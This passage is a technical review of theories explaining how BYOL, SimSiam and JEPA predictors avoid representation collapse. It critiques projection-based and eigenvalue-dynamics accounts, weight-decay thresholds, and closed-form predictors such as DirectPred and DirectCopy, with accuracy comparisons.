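with eigenvalues of 0.79 and 0.21. The gap is even wider when the target is the next moment in a sequence, as in *The Content-Geometry Tradeoff in World Models*. If the features make a quarter-turn at every time step, regression finds the quarter-turn and the loss is zero. Proposition 1 holds there without change, yet the predictor is a rotation and keeps every direction.

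When a batch has as many features as images, the columns of $Z$ can span the whole space. $H$ then becomes the identity and the loss is zero for any target, so a predictor that was optimal on each batch would leave the encoder nothing to learn from. Yet Grill and colleagues trained BYOL on batches of 256 images with 256 projector outputs and reached 71.8%, against 72.5% with 4,096 images. They used the default two-layer predictor and averaged gradients over several batches before each update. A trained predictor changes slowly over many batches, so the regression formula over the whole dataset describes it better than the formula for a single batch.

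Richemond and colleagues partly concede the point. They note in the appendix that the optimal predictor cannot be exactly a projection under their own noise model, and in the abstract they call it "close to an orthogonal projection". Whether it is close must be settled by measurement or further argument.

### What happens if the two branches come to agree

Proposition 2 offers such an argument for the end of training. Suppose the target features equal the online features plus random noise,

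$$Z'=Z+\sigma G ,$$

where $G$ is a matrix of independent random numbers, scaled so that its largest singular value is one, and $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. The regression formula becomes

$$P^*=I+\sigma\,(Z^\top Z)^{-1}Z^\top G .$$

If $\sigma$ falls to zero during training, the second term vanishes and the predictor becomes the identity. Richemond and colleagues call a loss that falls to zero an idealisation.

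The second term vanishes only if the noise shrinks faster than the features. The matrix $(Z^\top Z)^{-1}Z^\top$ can be as large as one divided by the smallest singular value of $Z$. If the noise has size 0.01 and the weakest direction has a singular value of 0.01, the error along that direction can be as large as 1. The proposition requires only that the features stay bounded, which limits the largest singular value but not the smallest. Under dimensional collapse some singular values go to zero, so the proposition implicitly excludes the case that matters most for a theory of collapse.

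A larger problem with the noise model is that it puts all the noise in the target. In regression, independent noise in the outcome doesn't bias the slope, so the average of $P^*$ over many noise draws is the identity, however large $\sigma$ is. If the model were right, a predictor fitted on enough data would be close to the identity from the first step, and no subspace would have to grow. In real training, both views contain noise, and their difference in the earlier notation is $e_+-e$. The term $-e$ makes this difference correlated with $z$, which pulls the eigenvalues down from one to the agreement ratio.

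Richemond and colleagues also derive from the identity limit that a linear encoder ends with decorrelated features. They use a result by Tian and colleagues that weight decay (a steady shrinking of all weights) drives the encoder's matrix $A$ and the predictor's matrix $P$ toward satisfying $AA^\top=P^\top P$. If $P$ is the identity, then $AA^\top$ is too. But $AA^\top$ is the feature correlation matrix only when the inputs have equal variance in every direction, which is not true of photographs.

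### Principal component analysis at a fixed rank

Proposition 4 concerns which directions the predictor keeps. It assumes that there are no augmentations and no moving average, that $P$ is exactly an orthogonal projection, and that its rank is a given number $k$. Since $P^\top P=P$, the average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|z-Pz\|^2=\operatorname{tr}(C_z)-\operatorname{tr}(PC_z),$$

the total energy of the features minus the energy inside the subspace that $P$ keeps. The loss is smallest when $P$ keeps the $k$ eigenvectors of $C_z$ with the largest eigenvalues. That is principal component analysis (PCA), the standard method for summarising data with a few directions.

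For features with energies of 10, 2 and 1.1, the best projection of rank one leaves a loss of 3.1, the best of rank two leaves 1.1, and rank three leaves none. Every extra direction lowers the loss, so minimizing it does not keep the rank at $k$. Under the proposition's assumptions, the target equals the online features, so the regression formula gives the identity. The theorem is correct, but it assumes the low rank and does not explain why a network would start with a small $k$ and move to a larger one.

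Richemond and colleagues connect this result to a surprising experiment. They wrote the predictor as the identity plus a learned correction, so that it began at the identity, and the network made no progress. Proposition 4 explains this, because the loss is already zero at the identity and gives no gradient. The failure is harder to reconcile with the wider account, in which successful training ends at the identity. If a network learns nothing when it starts there, the learning must happen while the predictor is some distance away. The propositions leave open how the rank grows during that time.

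### The moving average as a cheap orthonormalisation step

The account of how BYOL avoids collapse starts from Oja's rule, an old method for doing PCA on a stream of data. The rule keeps a running estimate $p$ of the strongest direction. Each step multiplies $p$ by $I+\eta C$, where $C$ is the correlation matrix and $\eta$ is the step size, and then rescales $p$ to length one. Suppose two directions have energies of 10 and 2, the step size is 0.1, and $p$ starts halfway between them. The weaker component is 60% of the stronger one after one step, 36% after two and 22% after three, so $p$ quickly converges to the strong direction.

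Finding several directions requires keeping several vectors and making them orthonormal (length one and at right angles to each other) after every step. Otherwise they would all converge to the same strongest direction, which is a form of dimensional collapse. The set of all such orthonormal collections is a Stiefel manifold, and a step that moves a point back onto it after a gradient update is a retraction. Retractions usually involve matrix operations that take a lot of computation.

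Richemond and colleagues argue that BYOL approximates a retraction without needing a separate step for it. On their account, a near-optimal predictor approximately equals its own square, and a slow moving average makes it nearly symmetric, so it is close to an orthogonal projection. Each gradient step followed by an update of the moving average then resembles a step of gradient descent on the manifold. They prove the analogy in one special case. A predictor of rank one, with no augmentations and no moving average, performs exactly the update of Krasulina's method, a 1969 relative of Oja's rule. They also point out that the gradient on a Stiefel manifold has an additional term, $-P\,F'(P)^\top P$, where $F'(P)$ is the ordinary gradient, and that this term might play the role of negative pairs in contrastive learning. BYOL's optimiser computes only the ordinary gradient, so its updates do not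 include this term.

*Spectral Ghost in Representation Learning* (Dai, Li and Schuurmans, 2026) gives a related description, classifying linear BYOL as a variational form of power iteration. Power iteration finds the strongest direction of a matrix by repeatedly multiplying a vector by it, as Oja's rule does in small steps. The comparison with PCA algorithms therefore does not depend on the predictor being a projection.

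The argument is weakest where it links the moving average to symmetry. In the regression formula, $C_+$ is symmetric because both branches have the same weights. A target that lags behind the online branch disturbs this symmetry, so from the formula alone we would expect a less symmetric predictor when the average is slow. Training might still produce symmetry in some other way. Tian and colleagues found that in BYOL with a moving average on STL-10, the trained predictor became symmetric on its own and its negative eigenvalues shrank toward zero.

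Their other experiments are hard to reconcile with the retraction account. If the moving average worked by making the predictor symmetric, forcing symmetry by hand should be able to replace it. Tian and colleagues tried this with a linear predictor and reported accuracy on STL-10 after 100 epochs:

| | Symmetric by force | Free |
|---|---|---|
| With moving average | 75.1% | 74.5% |
| Without moving average | 36.6% | 72.9% |

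On ImageNet without a moving average, a predictor forced to be symmetric reached 0.1% accuracy, which is chance, while an unconstrained one reached 68.1%. So a network can avoid collapse without the moving average, and the moving average must do something other than make the predictor symmetric.

### Measurements on the trained predictor

Richemond and colleagues averaged their curves of stable rank and trace over three 100-epoch training runs with different random seeds. The stable rank rose almost without interruption.

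A rise in both the trace and the stable rank doesn't establish that the eigenvalues separate into zeros and ones. If one eigenvalue of a 256-dimensional symmetric predictor is 1 and the other 255 rise together from 0.3 to 0.6, the trace rises from 77.5 to 154 and the stable rank from about 24 to 93, although no eigenvalue has moved from 0 to 1. The gap between the two curves, which would be zero for a projection, widens from about 54 to 61. So the evidence for the projection account is how close the two curves are.

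A second experiment varied the moving-average parameter $\tau$ and measured how far the final predictor $P$ was from its polar factor. Any square matrix can be written as $P=UH_P$, where $U$ is orthogonal (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) and $H_P$ is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues. The polar factor $U$ is the orthogonal matrix nearest to $P$. With the usual $\tau$, the distance fell during training. Lowering $\tau$ toward zero made the target follow the online weights more closely, and the distance then did not fall. Smaller values of $\tau$ tended to leave a larger distance at the end.

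This distance does not measure how close the predictor is to a projection. An orthogonal matrix has all its singular values equal to one, so the distance is

$$\|P-U\|_F=\sqrt{\sum_i(\sigma_i-1)^2}.$$

A projection onto 100 of 256 dimensions is $\sqrt{156}\approx12.5$ away from the nearest orthogonal matrix, but a rotation, which is not a projection, is at distance zero. The measure also depends on the predictor's scale, which doesn't affect BYOL's loss. For example, twice the identity is at distance 16. The experiment is therefore evidence about whether the predictor becomes full rank, which is the last stage of the account.

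Low values of $\tau$ also harm training in general. With the default predictor, Grill and colleagues found that lowering $\tau$ from 0.99 to 0.9 reduced accuracy by about four points, and that the features collapsed at $\tau = 0$. The predictor in a network that is training poorly may be far from orthogonal for many reasons, so the experiment can't show that the moving average acts as a retraction.

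### Four predictors without training

This view is most useful for designing algorithms. If the predictor should be close to a projection built from the features, one can compute such a matrix directly, and Richemond and colleagues did so in four ways. At each training step they computed $P$ from the current batch, added a ridge (a multiple $\alpha$ of the identity), averaged the result with earlier predictors, and used it in BYOL's loss to update the encoder. The averaging constant was 0.99 for most versions and 0.999 for one, so each predictor reflects a hundred or more batches.

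The Neumann predictor avoids the matrix inverse in the regression formula. For a matrix close to the identity, $(Z^\top Z)^{-1}\approx 2I-Z^\top Z$, which gives

$$P=2Z^\top Z'-Z^\top Z\,Z^\top Z' .$$

The code first divides $Z$ and $Z'$ by their largest singular values. If a direction has energy $u$ relative to the strongest one, the approximation multiplies its regression eigenvalue by $u(2-u)$. This factor is 1 for the strongest direction but 0.19 for one with a tenth of the energy, so this predictor suppresses weak directions much more than regression does.

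The Visser predictor aims at the square root of the correlation matrix $\Sigma=Z^\top Z/b$. It starts from $P_0=I/(2\eta)$ and repeats

$$P_{k+1}=P_k+\eta\,(\Sigma-P_k^2),$$

which stops changing when $P^2=\Sigma$. The step size $\eta$ is 0.001, so the start is 500 times the identity, and good results at 100 epochs took about 50 rounds. Fifty rounds bring an eigenvalue down from 500 to about 18 even if its target is zero. How far this predictor is from a multiple of the identity therefore depends on the scale of the features.

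The Newton-Schulz predictor finds the same square root faster. It sets $A_0=\Sigma/\|\Sigma\|_F$ and $B_0=I$, and repeats

$$A_{k+1}=\tfrac12A_k(3I-B_kA_k),\qquad B_{k+1}=\tfrac12(3I-B_kA_k)B_k .$$

For an eigenvalue of 0.25, $A$ goes through 0.344, 0.434 and 0.488 toward 0.5, while $B$ approaches the inverse root, 2. The default is nine rounds, but three already gave 68.0% at 100 epochs. A variant called NS² applies the procedure twice to get the fourth root. The paper's rationale is that if $P^2\approx P$, then $P$, its square root and its fourth root are all nearly the same.

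The Stiefel predictor approximates the nearest orthonormal matrix, $(\Sigma^\top\Sigma)^{-1/2}\Sigma^\top$, using nine Newton-Schulz rounds for the inverse root. For a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues, the exact formula gives $\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma=I$, which is the same as having no predictor, and BYOL without a predictor collapses. The Stiefel predictor differs from the identity only because the calculation stops early. Each round changes a scaled eigenvalue $y$ to $\tfrac12y(3-y^2)$, so after nine rounds 0.1 has become 1.00, 0.01 has become 0.37 and 0.001 has become 0.04. This soft step passes strong directions in full and blocks very weak ones, which is closer to a projection than any of the other three.

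The table gives ImageNet accuracies averaged over three seeds. The DirectCopy result comes from the paper's replication of that earlier closed-form method, which uses $\Sigma$ itself. The second column lists the eigenvalues that each formula would give, after full convergence and rescaling, for directions with energies of 10, 2 and 1.1 and agreement ratios of 0.90, 0.50 and 0.09.

| Predictor | Example eigenvalues | 100 epochs, no ridge | 100 epochs, best ridge | 300 epochs, best ridge |
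|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained linear | | 67.6 | | 71.5 (no ridge) |
| DirectCopy | 1, 0.20, 0.11 | 20.9 | 67.5 | 71.5 |
| Neumann | 1, 0.20, 0.02 | 61.2 | 68.5 | 71.8 |
| Visser | 1, 0.45, 0.33 | 68.4 | 68.4 | 71.6 |
| Newton-Schulz | 1, 0.45, 0.33 | 66.4 | 68.0 | 72.0 |
| NS² | 1, 0.67, 0.58 | 66.8 | 68.8 | 72.2 |
| Stiefel | 1, 1, 1 | 66.7 | 68.8 | 72.1 |

The best closed-form predictors beat the trained one by 1.2 points at 100 epochs and 0.7 at 300, and almost match default BYOL with its two-layer predictor (72.5%). Their advantage over other closed-form methods is smaller. DirectCopy also reaches 68.8% at 100 epochs with a ridge of 0.01, a value missing from the paper's grid, which moved in steps of 0.15. The main gain was a method that needs little tuning.

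These scores are weak evidence that the predictor works by being a projection. If the correlation matrix were close to a projection throughout training, its first, second and fourth roots would be nearly equal and the predictors based on them would perform alike. Without a ridge, DirectCopy scored 20.9% and Newton-Schulz 66.4%, so taking the square root changed the predictor substantially. The ridge also weakens the case for a projection, since NS² did best with $\alpha=0.9$. If its largest eigenvalue before the ridge is one, every eigenvalue afterwards lies between 0.9 and 1.9, so the predictor removes no direction and passes even the weakest at almost half the strength of the strongest. Richemond and colleagues defend the ridge as bringing the predictor closer to an orthogonal matrix, but that makes it less like a projection onto a small subspace.

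The paper also reports no accuracy for the regression predictor that Proposition 1 describes, although it includes code for it and an averaging constant of 0.8. In the STL-10 experiments of Tian and colleagues, this predictor did far worse than a trained one. Apart from Neumann, the methods that do well replace regression with a simpler choice, a symmetric matrix that has the same eigenvectors as the features and passes strong directions at least as well as weak ones.

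### Which spectra the paper plotted

Richemond and colleagues cite histograms from the runs with closed-form predictors for the claim that eigenvalues end near zero or one. The histograms show the singular values of the online features' correlation matrix, rescaled at each moment to lie between zero and one. The paper has no such plot for the trained predictor, and the evidence for that case is the curves of stable rank and trace.

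In the closed-form runs, the singular values started in one narrow peak near zero and ended in two peaks, one near zero and one near one. The two peaks were more clearly separated with Newton-Schulz than with DirectCopy. Across four predictors, a narrow peak near one was loosely associated with higher final accuracy. With the Neumann predictor and DirectCopy, a few directions became strong early and others followed steadily. With Newton-Schulz and Stiefel, the subspace grew slowly until about halfway through training and then changed abruptly.

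For DirectCopy and Newton-Schulz, the predictor is a power of the matrix in the histograms, apart from the ridge and the averaging over batches. Zero and one are unchanged by any positive power, so late in these runs the approximation $P\approx P^{1/2}$ is reasonable for the directions in the two peaks near zero and one, and the predictor before the ridge is roughly a projection whose rank has grown. Early on, when most singular values are close to zero relative to the largest, the approximation fails, as the gap between DirectCopy and Newton-Schulz suggests. The propositions do not establish that a trained predictor must also end up close to a projection, because they either concern the matrix $H$ or assume the rank and the agreement between branches in advance.

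## Second view: predictor and features grow together, and weak directions die

The propositions of the first view assume a rank for the predictor and don't explain how training produces it. Two years earlier, Tian and colleagues had analyzed how the weights change during training, using a linear model simple enough to solve. In their model, every direction of the feature space starts with a small predictor eigenvalue and a little feature energy. Each makes the other grow, while weight decay shrinks both. Directions that start above a threshold grow to a fixed size, and those that start below it shrink to zero in both the predictor and the features. The number of dimensions in use at the end of training is therefore the number of directions that started above the threshold.

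### The three coupled equations

The model has an online encoder $A$, which turns an input into features, a target encoder $A_{\mathrm t}$ and a predictor $W$. All three are matrices, and the loss leaves out the scaling to length one. Two further matrices describe the data: $X$ is the correlation matrix of the inputs after averaging each one over its augmentations, and $X'$ is the variance that the augmentations add. The matrix

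$$E=A_{\mathrm t}X-WA(X+X')$$

measures how the prediction error correlates with the input. For large batches and very small steps, training then follows

$$\dot W=\kappa\,EA^\top-\eta W,\qquad \dot A=W^\top E-\eta A,\qquad \dot A_{\mathrm t}=\beta\,(A-A_{\mathrm t}).$$

A dot means the rate of change over time. The constant $\eta$ is the weight decay, $\kappa$ is the predictor's learning rate relative to the encoder's, and $\beta$ is how fast the moving average follows the online weights. For SimSiam, $A_{\mathrm t}=A$ and the last equation is not needed.

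The predictor and the encoder learn from the same error, but each one's update multiplies that error by the other matrix. If either matrix is close to zero along some direction, the other barely learns along that direction.

### The balancing law

Multiply the predictor's equation on the left by $W^\top$ and the encoder's on the right by $A^\top$. Apart from the factor $\kappa$, both now contain the term $W^\top EA^\top$, so a subtraction removes the data, the augmentations and the target all at once. What remains is

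$$AA^\top=\frac1\kappa\,W^\top W+e^{-2\eta t}D,$$

where $D$ depends only on the starting weights. With any weight decay at all, the last term fades, and the encoder and the predictor end up with matching spectra. The predictor therefore cannot do all the learning by itself and leave the encoder, which is the part that people use afterwards, untouched.

Without weight decay, the effect of the starting weights on the features never fades. Tian and colleagues trained BYOL with a linear predictor on STL-10 for 100 epochs and reached 74.5% accuracy with weight decay and 70.6% without it. This fits the law, although weight decay also affects deep networks in other ways.

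### One pair of equations per direction

Three simplifying assumptions reduce the matrices to numbers. The target encoder is always a multiple of the online one, $A_{\mathrm t}=\tau A$, where $\tau$ is small while the online encoder grows fast and approaches one as the online encoder settles. In every direction, the data have variance one and the augmentations add noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The predictor is symmetric throughout training.

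If the predictor also shares its eigenvectors with $F=AXA^\top$, the correlation matrix of the part of the features that two views have in common, each direction evolves on its own. Write $p$ for the predictor's eigenvalue along it and $s$ for the shared feature energy. Then

$$\dot p=\kappa s\,[\tau-(1+\sigma^2)p]-\eta p,\qquad \dot s=2ps\,[\tau-(1+\sigma^2)p]-2\eta s .$$

Such a direction, together with its pair of numbers, is called a mode. With $\tau=1$, the bracket is positive while $p$ is below the agreement ratio $1/(1+\sigma^2)$, so prediction pushes both numbers up until the predictor reaches its regression value. A negative eigenvalue $p$ climbs back toward zero because both terms in its equation are positive, while the features along that direction lose energy.

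### Fixed points under weight decay

Once the starting weights no longer matter, the balancing law gives $\kappa s=p^2$ for each mode. Substituting this into the equation for $p$ leaves

$$\dot p=p^2\,[\tau-(1+\sigma^2)p]-\eta p .$$

The growth term is proportional to $p^2$ and the decay term only to $p$, so decay wins for very small eigenvalues. Setting the rate to zero gives $p=0$ or $(1+\sigma^2)p^2-\tau p+\eta=0$, and therefore

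$$p_\pm=\frac{1}{2(1+\sigma^2)}\Big(\tau\pm\sqrt{\tau^2-4(1+\sigma^2)\,\eta}\,\Big) .$$

Both zero and $p_+$ are stable. The value between them, $p_-$, is a threshold below which a mode decays to zero and above which it converges to $p_+$. If $\eta$ exceeds $\tau^2/\big(4(1+\sigma^2)\big)$, the square root has no real value, and zero is the only fixed point.

Take $\tau=1$, an augmentation variance of 0.25 and a weight decay of 0.05. The threshold is about 0.054 and the stable value about 0.746, a little under the agreement ratio of 0.8. For a mode at 0.03 the growth term is 0.0009 and the decay term 0.0015, so it dies. At 0.08 the terms are 0.0058 and 0.0040, so it grows. More weight decay raises the threshold and lowers the value that the survivors reach:

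| Weight decay | Threshold | Stable value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 0.054 | 0.746 |
| 0.10 | 0.117 | 0.683 |
| 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| above 0.20 | none | every mode dies |

The predictor's eigenvalues in the surviving directions all end at the same value, because the model assumes that every direction has the same augmentation variance. Dividing the final predictor by its largest eigenvalue therefore gives exactly an orthogonal projection. The first view starts from this pattern, but here it follows from the equal-variance assumption.

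Modes that start smaller take longer to grow. With the numbers above, a mode that starts at 0.2 reaches 0.7 after about 11 units of time, while modes that start at 0.08 and 0.06 take about 30 and 54 to reach the same value. If a predictor has only the modes at 0.2 and 0.08, its stable rank starts at 1.16, dips to about 1.03 when the faster mode reaches 0.7, and then climbs to 2 as the slower one catches up. So the theory does produce a rising rank through slower modes, but only after a dip that is not obvious in the BYOL curves on ImageNet.

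### Keeping the eigenvectors aligned

All this presupposes that the predictor and $F$ share their eigenvectors, which two random matrices do not. Tian and colleagues proved that the mismatch, which they measure by $FW-WF$, shrinks exponentially as long as the matrix

$$K=(1+\sigma^2)\big(\tfrac{\kappa}{2}F+W^2\big)-\tau W+\tfrac32\eta I$$

has only eigenvalues safely above zero. For a balanced mode in the example, the eigenvalue of $K$ is $1.875p^2-\tau p+0.075$. With $\tau=1$ this is negative for every $p$ between 0.09 and 0.44. A growing mode has to pass through that range, and when two modes are in it at once, any small misalignment between them gets worse.

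A slow moving average can prevent this, because $\tau$ is low while the features are growing. In the example, $K$ stays positive at every $p$ if $\tau$ is below 0.75. The price is a higher threshold. With $\tau$ held at 0.6, the threshold is 0.107, and the mode at 0.08 that would have grown now dies. If $\tau$ stays below 0.5, everything dies. Tian and colleagues describe the moving average as an automatic curriculum, which sets a low goal for $p$ at first and raises it as the features settle. (Other accounts give the moving average a different job.)

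This explains why, in their experiments, a predictor forced to be symmetric fails without a moving average while an unconstrained one does fine. It also suggested two repairs. The first is to apply weight decay to the predictor alone, which slows its growth relative to the features. On STL-10 this raised the accuracy of the symmetric predictor without a moving average from 36.6% to 71.1%. Removing all weight decay gave only 43.0%, so the gain comes from decaying the predictor but not the rest of the network. The second repair is a higher learning rate for the predictor, which worked on both STL-10 and CIFAR-10. The explanation for this one is weaker than it appears, because once the balancing law holds, $\kappa s$ equals $p^2$ and the learning-rate ratio cancels out of the condition on $K$. A faster predictor can therefore only help before the two spectra have balanced.

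### What the spectra on STL-10 looked like

Tian and colleagues recorded spectra for BYOL on STL-10 with a ResNet-18 encoder (a smaller image network), and the results fit this view. Some directions grew while others shrank toward zero, over several orders of magnitude, and the predictor's negative eigenvalues vanished. They also measured the angle between each eigenvector $v$ of the feature matrix and $Wv$, which is zero when $v$ is an eigenvector of the predictor with a positive eigenvalue. These angles fell toward zero during training.

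The model has all of these features, so the qualitative match is good, but it doesn't test the threshold. A direction can also lose energy because the two views disagree along it, and a plot of falling eigenvalues doesn't show whether a mode started too low or never had a stable value to reach.

### DirectPred

If training ends with matching spectra and shared eigenvectors, one can skip the training of the predictor and write down the result. Tian and colleagues' closed-form predictor, DirectPred, estimates $F$ with a moving average over batches, finds its eigenvectors and eigenvalues $s_j$, and gives the predictor the same eigenvectors with eigenvalues

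$$p_j=\sqrt{s_j}+\epsilon\max_i s_i .$$

The square root comes from the balancing law. The small constant $\epsilon$ lifts the weakest directions so that they can still learn.

On ImageNet at 300 epochs, DirectPred reached 72.4%, compared with 69.9% for a linear predictor trained by gradient descent and 72.5% for BYOL's default two-layer predictor. At 60 epochs, with a simpler training recipe, the figures were 64.4%, 59.4% and 64.7%, in the same order. However, Grill and colleagues' linear predictor had reached 71.5% at 300 epochs, and against that baseline DirectPred would be less than a point ahead.

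In a side experiment, they subtracted a constant from every $s_j$ before taking the root and set negative results to zero, so the predictor ignored the weakest directions. With a constant of 0.1, accuracy on STL-10 fell from about 77% to 47%, with large differences between runs. When gradient descent updated the predictor on every other batch, accuracy recovered to 75%. Directions that the predictor ignores seem to get stuck, and these gradient updates seem to be enough to free them.

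The mode equations also explain why the regression-optimal predictor failed on STL-10, where it reached only 35 to 41% with a moving average. The regression value of $p$ is $\tau/(1+\sigma^2)$, which makes the bracket in both equations zero. The encoder then gets no gradient from the loss in any direction, and only weight decay still acts on it. The small regularising term that Tian and colleagues added leaves a small gradient. They make the same point about predictors that learn very fast. Since $s$ ends at $p^2/\kappa$, the features hardly grow when $\kappa$ is large. This version of the argument concerns the absolute size of the features, which should not matter much in their experiments because the loss scales all outputs to length one.

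### Which directions survive: DirectSet and DirectCopy

If all directions have the same augmentation variance, whether a mode dies depends only on where it starts. *Towards Demystifying Representation Learning with Non-contrastive Self-supervision* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studies which directions the encoder keeps when the augmentations disturb only some of them.

Their inputs have variance one in every direction. The augmentations add noise of variance $\sigma^2$ inside a subspace of nuisance directions and change nothing in the remaining subspace, $S$. The encoder is one square matrix that starts at $\delta I$, the target shares its weights, and the predictor is a power of the correlation matrix. They call this family DirectSet($\alpha$):

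$$W=\frac{F^\alpha}{\|F^\alpha\|}+\epsilon I .$$

DirectPred is the case $\alpha=\tfrac12$. For the proof they dropped the normalisation and set $\epsilon=0$. If the weight decay lies between $\frac{1}{4(1+\sigma^2)}$ and $\frac14$, and the starting scale $\delta$ is large enough, the encoder converges to

$$A=\Big(\frac{1+\sqrt{1-4\eta}}{2}\Big)^{1/(2\alpha)}P_S ,$$

a multiple of the orthogonal projection onto the directions that augmentation leaves intact. With $\sigma^2=1$, $\eta=0.2$ and $\alpha=1$, an encoder that starts above 0.53 times the identity ends at 0.85 times the projection. If it starts lower, it goes to zero everywhere.

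By the same threshold as before, nuisance directions have a stable nonzero value only if the weight decay $\eta$ is below $\frac{1}{4(1+\sigma^2)}$, and undisturbed directions only if it is below $\frac14$. Weight decay between these two values therefore removes the nuisance directions and keeps the rest. With less weight decay all directions remain, and with more they all shrink to zero. Wang and colleagues also proved that if the right answer on a later task depends only on the $r$ dimensions of $S$, the projection reduces the number of labelled examples needed. A number proportional to $r$ is enough, whereas raw inputs would need a number proportional to the full dimension.

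The theorem applies to a network whose augmentations respect a clean split between useful and useless directions, and the last step assumes that the task respects the same split. The experiments are consistent with it. On CIFAR-10, features trained with more weight decay had fewer large eigenvalues after 100 epochs. Accuracy on STL-10 was 71.9% with no weight decay, 77.8% at 0.0004, 77.7% at 0.001 and 58.1% at 0.01.

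For practical use, they proposed setting $\alpha=1$, a method they named DirectCopy. The predictor is then the scaled feature correlation matrix plus a small multiple of the identity, so there is no need to compute eigenvectors. The table compares DirectCopy with the other predictors. The 60- and 300-epoch ImageNet results are from Tian and colleagues, and the 100-epoch results are from Wang and colleagues.

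| Predictor | STL-10, 100 epochs | STL-10, 500 epochs | ImageNet, 60 epochs | ImageNet, 100 epochs | ImageNet, 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained linear | 75.1 | 75.3 | 59.4 | 68.6 | 69.9 |
| DirectPred | 77.9 | 78.9 | 64.4 | 68.5 | 72.4 |
| DirectCopy | 77.8 | 83.0 | | 68.8 | |

DirectCopy was clearly best on STL-10 in long runs, slightly behind DirectPred on CIFAR-100, and level with everything else on ImageNet. The trained linear predictor scored as well as DirectPred on ImageNet at 100 epochs, so DirectPred's advantage there came mostly from comparison with a weaker training recipe. The small effect of the exact power is more interesting for the theory. On STL-10 at 100 epochs, powers of 2, 1, ½ and ¼ all gave accuracies between 76.8% and 77.8%, although only ½ matches the balancing law. As with the closed-form predictors of the first view, sharing the features' eigenvectors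 seems to matter more than the exact eigenvalues.

In the linear model, a moderate $\epsilon$ lowers the threshold, and a slightly larger one removes it, so undisturbed directions grow from any starting point. Beyond a second limit, the stable nonzero value also disappears. Results on STL-10 matched these predictions, with accuracy of 76.6% at $\epsilon = 0$, 78.1% at $\epsilon = 0.1$, and 31.1% at $\epsilon = 1$.

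### Isotropic data, a symmetric predictor and a proportional target

The mode equations rest on three simplifications, none of which holds in a real network. Photographs do not have equal variance in every direction, and the predictor is asymmetric at the start of training. A single $\tau$ also cannot describe the target if some modes are growing while others die, because the moving average lags most along the directions that change fastest.

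Tian and colleagues had partial answers. They showed that the predictor's fixed point is symmetric if there is weight decay and the other two assumptions hold. In their simulations, the online and target encoders stayed about 90% correlated even with a slow moving average. For unequal variances, an appendix solves the case where there is no weight decay, $X$ and $X'$ share their eigenvectors, and the starting weights line up with those eigenvectors.

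Ponce and colleagues removed the assumptions from the description of the fixed points. They found that, if the encoder keeps every input direction, the predictor at any fixed point of training with stop-gradient or a moving average must be

$$W=C_+\,(C_z+\eta I)^{-1},$$

whatever the data. This is the regularised regression predictor, with the weight decay as the regulariser. In the example above it gives $0.557/(0.696+0.05)=0.746$, as it should. So the predictor that performs so badly when one imposes it from the first step is the correct one at the end, and its failure has to do with the route. The fixed points fall into a limited number of families, and within a family the encoders differ only by a rotation of the features. For data arbitrarily close to any given data, they proved that such fixed points exist when the weight decay is small.

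Their simplest case has inputs with a single direction. Let $u$ be its shared variance and $v$ its total variance. A nonzero fixed point exists only if $u^2\ge4\eta v$, so what decides survival is the shared variance times the agreement ratio, which must be at least $4\eta$. If several directions do not mix, the same rule applies to each. Take the three directions from the worked example in the first section, now as variances of the inputs, with a weight decay of 0.05:

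| Shared variance | Agreement ratio | Threshold | Final eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.006 | 0.894 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.056 | 0.444 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | none | 0 |

Divided by the largest, the predictor's eigenvalues are 1, 0.50 and 0. Weight decay makes the smallest exactly zero, where the regression formula alone gave 0.10, but it doesn't raise the middle one to 1. The original model's eigenvalues took only two values because the variances were equal.

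Ponce and colleagues' formula requires the encoder to keep every input direction and to have more outputs than inputs. It therefore leaves out the fixed points at which some directions have died. The second requirement also doesn't hold for images, which have far more input dimensions than the 256 outputs of a projector.

The claim about stability is even harder to accept. They state that, for inputs of more than one dimension, the fixed points are in general asymptotically stable, meaning that training that starts near one converges to it. But if two input directions don't mix and one is exactly at its threshold, a small push upward makes that direction grow and a small push downward makes it die. Slightly different data would move the threshold without making it stable, so unstable thresholds also exist in higher dimensions.

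In their simulations with one input direction, every run converged to either the larger fixed point or zero. Training reached the larger fixed point in 92.8% of 10,000 trials with a moving average and 82.0% without one. By their condition, only about half of the parameter settings they describe allow a nonzero fixed point, so the percentages presumably count only those settings.

Real training may not reach a fixed point. Ponce and colleagues ran the code of V-JEPA, a JEPA for video, for 300,000 steps with a constant learning rate, and the weight updates never shrank to zero. Accuracy levelled off with a moving average but rose and then declined without one. A fixed-point analysis is therefore at best a guide to where such a run is heading.

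### The threshold under other losses and without weight decay

The weight-decay threshold also depends on the loss. BYOL and SimSiam scale both outputs to length one, but the model omits this step. *Feature Normalization Prevents Collapse of Non-contrastive Learning Dynamics* (Bao, 2023) includes it for inputs and networks of very high dimension, where the feature vector has nearly the same length for every input. The equation for a mode then contains the overall size of the weights, so it changes as weight decay shrinks them, and a stable nonzero value can appear even if none existed at the start.

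Bao also trained SimSiam on CIFAR-10 with much heavier weight decay than the default of 0.0001, and accuracy stayed above chance. However, the learning rate was only $5\times10^{-6}$, which also slows the shrinking and makes the test milder. Wang and colleagues likewise got 58.1% at a weight decay of 0.01, which is poor but far above the 10% of a collapsed network. Bao reports that both methods collapse immediately without the scaling, whereas Grill and colleagues still got 67.4% on ImageNet, so the importance of the scaling must depend on the rest of the training setup. Total collapse above a fixed weight decay is the linear model's least reliable prediction, but its relative claim, that decay removes the directions along which the views agree least, doesn't depend on the exact threshold.

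De Melo Costa and colleagues derive a similar condition for JEPAs without weight decay. They treat the predictor as given and ask whether an encoder close to zero will grow. If the predictor multiplies every direction by $p$ and the target features are not masked, the encoder grows along a direction only if $p$ is below the agreement ratio, which is the same condition as Tian and colleagues' bracket. Weight decay adds a lower limit, and in the example $p$ has to lie between 0.054 and 0.746 instead of between 0 and 0.8. They found the predicted boundary between learning and collapse in more than 800 configurations of a small JEPA for tabular data.

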